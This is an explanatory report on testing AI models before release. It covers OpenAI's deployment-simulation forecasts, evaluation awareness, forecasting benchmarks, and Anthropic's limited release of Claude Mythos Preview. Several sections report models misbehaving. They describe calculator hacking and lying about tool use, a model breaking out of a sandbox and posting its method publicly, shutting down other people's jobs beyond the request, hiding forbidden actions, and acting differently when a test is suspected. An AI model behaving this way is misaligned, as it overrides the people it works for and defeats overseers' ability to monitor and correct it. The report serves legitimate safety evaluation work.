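Before looking at the outcomes, the team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change guess. The test used a standard score for forecasts of how often something happens. Let p be the forecast rate, N the number of real replies graded after release, and K the number that showed the behaviour. Then

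score = −[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if the simulation had no real advantage over the no-change guess, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about two times in three.

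The result of that comparison depended on a few behaviours. Relative to the other method, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools. Excluding fabricated facts alone would give the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would put it much further behind. Twenty behaviours in one release are too few to show which method forecasts rates better.

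Carroll's team points out that the simulation beat a no-change guess on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is encouraging, because large changes matter most to a release decision. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change, and a no-change guess will inevitably do badly on behaviours selected because they changed. A developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the team's published rates, which are rounded, eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight cases.

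The same difficulty affects the correlation of 0.91 that the team found, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of predicted and real rates. Common behaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so a guess that nothing will change can also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 for both the simulation and the no-change guess.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The second set was therefore blind to the results but not produced entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change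 guess look much worse than it was, and a coding error had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts.

| Forecasts | Test against the no-change guess | Test against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final version, with both mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts that the team made wholly before release did not beat either rival at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The team discloses all of this, including corrections that hurt its own case, and says that nobody should treat the final win over hard prompts as confirmed. But The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% without the failed comparison, and the team's own forum post credits the figure to the GPT-5.4 study, although the figure pools three releases,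 two of which the team analysed only in retrospect.

### Where the errors came from

The method's best discovery was that GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This "calculator hacking" was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and when the team later ran its audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, the audit found it. This is some evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can expose a fault nobody had listed, but it is only one fault, and a fairly common one. The method's worst forecast was also about calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

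A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, the team first had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. The team then compared this replay with one in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and environment, so any gap between them had to come from the change in conversations.

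The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team thinks this was mainly because itLonger generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem it says it has since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be considerably better, and a new set of predictions frozen before a launch would test this. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out, so a forecast may look accurate only by luck.

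Changes in traffic limit precision even with perfect software. The team found that rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new system prompts. Sampling only the most recent conversations may help, but not much if a new model attracts new uses, because the old conversations contain no examples of them.

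Tools make a realistic environment much harder to build. A coding agent might read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses and gave it a copy of the code from the right date, the record of the original task, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

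The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model compared real and simulated versions of the same work and tried to pick the real one. It chose the fake only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra materials, but 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and a model may be poor at noticing its own habits. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself gave better evidence, because the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Before GPT-5.5's release, the same method predicted that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

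### Whether models can tell a replay from a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that real people wrote them. Carroll's team gave finished transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled nearly all the traditional test runs as tests, usually because of obvious cues like exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled some real conversations as tests, mostly ones where users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

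The second measure was how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. The third was how often it engaged in "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

| Measure of evaluation awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
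| Metagaming (alignment tests only) | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones on all three measures. On the first, OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones. This measure shows how recognisable a transcript is to a reader who has all of it, which may differ from what the model noticed while it was working.

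Rates in other tests vary widely with the setting and the measure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work that found evaluation awareness in 17–21% of automated audits for some models. In these audits, one AI model invents a scenario to test another for misbehaviour. When researchers paired audits with transcripts from real use, the audit was judged less realistic in 95% of cases. In the paper's own technique, the auditor drafts, criticises and rewrites each message before sending it. This raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6 audits judged more realistic than the real transcript from 10% to 26%.

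In robot simulations, *SayDo* (2026) found that models suspected a test in 19% of dangerous tasks requiring a single reply and 6% of longer ones in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% where it did not.

That gap suggests that tests underestimate danger but does not prove it, because an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one *SayDo* episode, the model concluded that it was in a simulated test, reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and then poured it. Experiments also differ on how much awareness of testing changes behaviour. In the one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reasoning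 about evaluation reduced covert behaviour, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers.

A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore separates suspicion of a simulation, which could make a test overstate misbehaviour, from suspicion of an alignment test, which could make it understate misbehaviour. In a majority of their runs in its simulated computer environments, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

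Reading a model's reasoning can miss that the model recognised a test if it never says so, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, after an interaction had ended, whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the share of runs in which the model brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness was falling. OpenAI's list of 20 behaviours includes such remarks, and their real rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. The newer model might have suspected tests less often, or only mentioned them less often.

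Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem in ordinary chat, but an agent may still be especially likely to suspect a test in the situations where it is most likely to misbehave. A reply to the team's forum post suggested that models mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both simulations and real use. Carroll's team notes that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour.

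### What outsiders can check

OpenAI built the method, tested it on its own models, graded the replies with its own model and compared them with its own private records. Nobody else can repeat the main study without access to ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, to see how close an outsider could get. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

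The team had each new model rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private data. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour in real use, it was right 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but not accurate enough to decide a release. WildChat replays did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

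Public chat data is much better suited to predicting behaviour in short chats than in work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents than for the rest. Outsiders also lack access to a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

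Public data can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge how often each misbehaved. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which looks for severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may therefore provide some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll note that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as making things up, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about severe ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

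One other developer, Reflection, has used part of this approach. It compared how often its open-weight model Beam mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in replies to WildChat prompts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rates were similar except in tests designed to talk the model out of its refusals, where Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt. Reflection used the comparison to judge whether its tests looked realistic. It did not forecast how often Beam would misbehave and then check the forecast against real use, so its work does not replicate OpenAI's main result. Another developer could do that with its own traffic, and Carroll's team encourages other companies to check how well public data predicts their models' behaviour.

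### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can only reveal a failure that occurs in the sample. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, and its developer replays 1 million. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.905, so the replay has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

| True frequency of the failure | 200,000 replays | 1 million replays | 10 million replays |
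|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, testers need about three times as many conversations as the average number between occurrences, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations requires about 30 million. The grader or audit must also recognise the failure when it appears. The team claimed that GPT-5.4 introduced no new misbehaviour, assuming that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The claim therefore covers only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI estimates that the lowest measurable rate for known behaviours is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

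If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had held just one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have happened about 50 times a week. That hardly matters if the failure is a harmless oddity, but it matters a great deal if ChatGPT gives detailed help with a biological weapon. For a failure of that kind, the share of flaws that the test catches, s in the calculation of a test's value, would be at most about 0.1.

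Carroll's team suggests sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for it. If a developer could identify a tenth of its traffic that contained nearly all the dangerous cases, a million replays from that tenth would have about a 63% chance of including the failure, instead of 10%. But the developer would need to know roughly which conversations were dangerous, and this doesn't help if the failure depends on a new tool that the old conversations never used. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and deliberately hostile tests, which can show that such a failure is possible.

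## Measuring a model's own forecasting skill before release

Deployment simulation predicts how a model will behave, but it doesn't measure how well the model itself predicts events, such as an election result or next month's oil price. Testers can mark an answer to a mathematics problem at once, but they have to wait for the outcome to mark a forecast, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. Customers are already buying AI forecasts, with hedge funds among the quickest, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

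### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Testers average the scores over many questions.

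Honest forecasts do best under this rule. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second depends only on the question, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A poor forecaster can therefore score better than a good one by answering easier questions, so a comparison is fair only if both answer the same set.

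An average score can still hide the skill that matters most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right but guesses on the rest averages 0.125. Another has no special skill on the rare events but lowers its coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15. It averages about 0.1 and looks better, although a buyer worried about rare disasters would prefer the first.

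### Why past events make a poor test

A backtest is the quick way to test a forecaster. Testers choose questions that have already resolved, try to restrict the model to what people knew at some earlier date, and score its answers immediately. But information from after that date leaks in.

Some leaked answers come through training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but they mean it as guidance for users. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This might have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The release date is a safer boundary, but it can't be used for a model that has not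 been released. Testers of such a model need questions about events after its training ended, and few of those questions will have resolved.

Date-limited searches can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and pages about US politics ranked high, although the date became famous only in January 2021. Even when every page is old, the ranking may reflect what people later found important. Another search, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page about a Japanese organisation that mentioned its Nobel Prize, which was announced that October.

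The choice of questions can also give away the answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because "yes" could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another. One set of yes-or-no questions written afterwards from news reports had a different fault, in that even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of them correctly.

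Testers can fix the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test. Other kinds of leakage are harder to prevent. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that leakage inflated any particular claim, and they accept that rankings may still hold if leakage helps all models equally. But a new model usually has later training data than its predecessor, so leakage would favour the new model in the comparison that a developer wants to advertise.

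### Questions that are still open

The clean alternative is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Software generates some of these, called "dataset questions", from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. Others, called "market questions", come from sites where people bet on events or publish forecasts.

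A new entry joins ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about 10 days. The main leaderboard takes 50 days. Hassabis's plan gives testers up to 30 days before a release, so a model could appear on the preliminary leaderboard in that time but not on the main one.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. "Indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the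 same people would have done on questions they never saw. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objected not only to the old baseline but also that the superforecasters had worked largely alone with little updating, although they usually discuss and revise their forecasts. It also pointed to the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that copies the market can score well without adding anything to it. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving every model the price and measuring how far each improves on it, which would answer this objection.

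The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval that avoids both problems (Metaculus, 2026). A team of ten professional human forecasters, the "Pros", answers the same questions as the bots during the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of the best bots, combined into a team, for each season with a human comparison. A score of zero means the bots and Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

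| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement since 2025 is large. Any lead or deficit the bots have today is too small to measure with tests of this size. In spring the two sides shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

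The best-known result comes from another Metaculus competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours.

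The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, which helps explain how a bot could win it while the Pros stayed level with the best bots elsewhere. Winners of large contests have also usually been lucky. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by betting everything on one big event, such as an election, that decides many of the questions. If it guesses right, it beats more careful rivals. The Cup is good evidence that AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters, but a single win is weak evidence of how large their advantage is.

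### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better by 0.01 in average Brier score. Suppose also that the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. (Both numbers are illustrative.) After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is 0.15 ÷ √n. For the true gap to equal two standard errors,

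0.01 = 2 × 0.15 ÷ √n, so √n = 30 and n = 900

A tester with 900 questions would still miss the two-standard-error mark about half the time, because luck is about as likely to push the observed gap below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of reaching the mark, the tester needs about 1,800 questions.

| Independent questions | Two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 99, as in Metaculus's spring comparison | 0.030 |
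| 225, the minimum for ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard | 0.020 |
| 900 | 0.010 |
| 3,600 | 0.005 |

Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written before the July results, put superforecasters at about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI at 0.059. On the same assumptions, a gap that size would reach two standard errors with 225 questions.

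Real questions are seldom independent. If twenty questions depend on whether a war ends, a forecaster that is right about the war will probably do well on most of them, so the tester learns less than from twenty unrelated questions. Suppose that questions come in groups of ten and that the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average then rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the number of questions needed rises from 900 to 2,520. In an early count of ForecastBench's questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of 6,402 came from one database of armed conflicts. Spreading the test over different subjects and several separate periods helps more than adding questions of the same kind, but a developer about to release a model doesn't have time to test over several periods.

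### Checks that work on release day

Testers can check immediately whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to each of two candidates when only one can win, a gambler could sell a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of this kind of guaranteed profit.

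"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tests models with ten checks. In the negation check, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. In the conditional check, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. If a model thinks a law has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 40% chance of being struck down, it should give 20% to both happening. A model fails the negation check on a question if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed it more than half the time.

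The team then compared inconsistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked the Brier score perfectly. For comparison, the last row shows how well mistakes on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, tracked the score.

| Measure | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news reports |
|---|---|---|
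| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Mistakes on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did best on the first set and well on the second. But with ten checks and variants of only eight models, one check may stand out partly by chance. More capable models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for some of the correlation. On this measure of inconsistency, the combined checks tracked accuracy only a little better than MMLU did. A second, statistical measure raised the combined figures to 0.85 and 0.66.

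A developer could also train a model to pass consistency checks. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly, because its probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, but its forecasts are useless. When researchers adjusted one model's answers to make them more consistent, they found no reliable gain in accuracy. Simple checks may not separate newer models at all. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already did very well on checks such as not giving bitcoin a better chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000. Consistency checks are therefore best for catching bad forecasters before launch, and can't show that a model forecasts well.

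Testers could also take a shortcut by using a simulated world, as in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which they can run forward without waiting for real events. They can only learn whether skill in a simulation carries over to real elections and oil prices by scoring the model on real questions that have resolved.

### The model and the software around it

Most systems that compete with top human forecasters are more than a single model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Its score measures the whole system, so a customer who buys access to just one of those models shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

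In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt to compare the models alone. The GPT-5.1 bot came first with 11.3 points and the newer GPT-5.2 bot scored 8.6, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so about 300 questions were not enough to show which was better. None of these bots reached the top ten in the main tournament, where outside developers could add whatever they liked to the models. After an earlier season, Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses frontier models, choices about the surrounding software make a much larger difference.

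Search is the hardest part to separate from the model's own skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues that good search may be the most critical component of forecasting. Yet when Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, the differences in their scores were small enough that they could be due to chance. Both can be true if forecasting depends heavily on having decent search but little on which decent provider supplies it. A developer can test the model separately by giving the old and new models the same saved search results, then repeat the test with the tools customers will get.

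Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a commentary from late 2026, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, a developer can't cite the Metaculus Cup result as evidence of its new chatbot's forecasting skill, even if the winning bot ran on one of its models.

### What a developer could claim at launch

An honest claim about a model's forecasting skill would state which questions were used, what the model was compared with, which tools it had and the margin of error. With invented numbers, it might read: "On 400 varied questions that opened after training ended and resolved before launch, the new model's Brier score was 0.02 lower than its predecessor's, with a margin of error of 0.015 (two standard errors). Both models had the same prompt and search results." The developer would have to freeze the model several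 weeks before release. If many of the questions were related, it would also need to widen the margin of error.

A claim about forecasting accuracy made before release would cover only events a few weeks ahead, because later events would not have resolved yet. For longer forecasts, the developer could publish the model's date-stamped predictions on launch day and let outsiders score them later, much as OpenAI registered its predictions about GPT-5.4. Until they are scored, the developer could say that the model gives consistent probabilities for events in 2028, but not that they are accurate.

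A claim about forecasting skill should also not extend to advice. A company deciding whether to raise its prices needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if it does. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute was working on a new benchmark to measure how much they had improved.

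## Claude Mythos Preview: test results that limited a release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not offer it to the public. It gave the model to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with safeguards.

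### What Anthropic's own tests found

During training, Anthropic's staff saw that the model would be unusually capable, and for the first time they checked a model's alignment before letting colleagues use it widely. For 24 hours only a small group had access, while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of checks. They looked for hidden goals, tried to talk the model into stealing its own weights, and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, much as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. They found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on 24 February.

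The worst behaviour was found only after that. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a locked-down computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone else's similar jobs. In rare cases the model did something forbidden and tried to hide it. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted its training in response.

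Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour check missed these problems. Its automated auditor cannot easily simulate the long working sessions in which such incidents occur. The small group testing the model used it in fewer ways than a whole company would, and with only one day, they focused on blatant faults. The incidents were also hard to catch because they were rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool.

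Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on nearly every measure, yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. People give a more capable model harder jobs, more access and less supervision, so its misbehaviour can do more damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misbehaviour becomes half as common but each case does five times the damage. Expected harm then rises to two and a half times its previous level, but an alignment evaluation that counts cases would show an improvement.

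Anthropic limited the release because of the model's cyber results. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, the model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran in each of ten attempts, so the puzzles had become too easy to be informative. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

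Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded far more often, but almost all its successes relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 trials provided much less evidence than 250 independent trials would have. It still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test.

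The work on real software was more persuasive than the benchmark results, because a flaw that a maintainer confirms and repairs is direct evidence of what the model can do in practice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

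### A decision outside the framework

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, as the company stated in a footnote to the system card. In its formal assessment, which covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It restricted the release because of a separate judgement about hacking. If-then commitments are supposed to settle such decisions in advance but did not settle this one, although the tests still changed what Anthropic did.

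Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected models with similar skills to spread soon, perhaps to developers less concerned about safety, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

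The limited release avoids part of Commey's objection that withholding a model leaves defenders waiting while sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Large defenders got the model immediately, but a small hospital or town council would benefit only when its suppliers repaired their products.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those challenges test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and, by AISI's estimate, would take a person 20 hours. The model began with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. It was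 the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI later received a newer version of the model and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Cooling Tower is a second simulated network, which includes industrial control systems.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
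|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version in AISI's April report | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time by chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

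These results support the claim that someone who already had access to a small, badly defended network could direct this model to take it over. They don't show what would happen on a well-defended network, because AISI's tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In another outside test that Anthropic describes, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The failures are also limited evidence of what the model can't do. AISI expected scores to rise with a larger token budget, and in April the model got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so that failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

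Test results depend on which version of the model was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, distinguishes an early version from the stronger one that partners received on 7 April. Some testers had only the early version, so their results set a minimum for the model that partners used. A developer could prevent this mismatch by freezing the model before outside testing starts, but that would lengthen the delay.

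### METR's 16 hours

METR measured something broader. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that it collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and runs the model on each task six times. It then fits a curve relating success to task length. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

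P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 1/2 whatever the value of b, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR estimated that h was "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR said it could still use its tasks to distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not to make precise comparisons in this range. AISI was running out of hard tasks too. Its longest self-contained cyber task was 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more every time, even on a small token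 budget.

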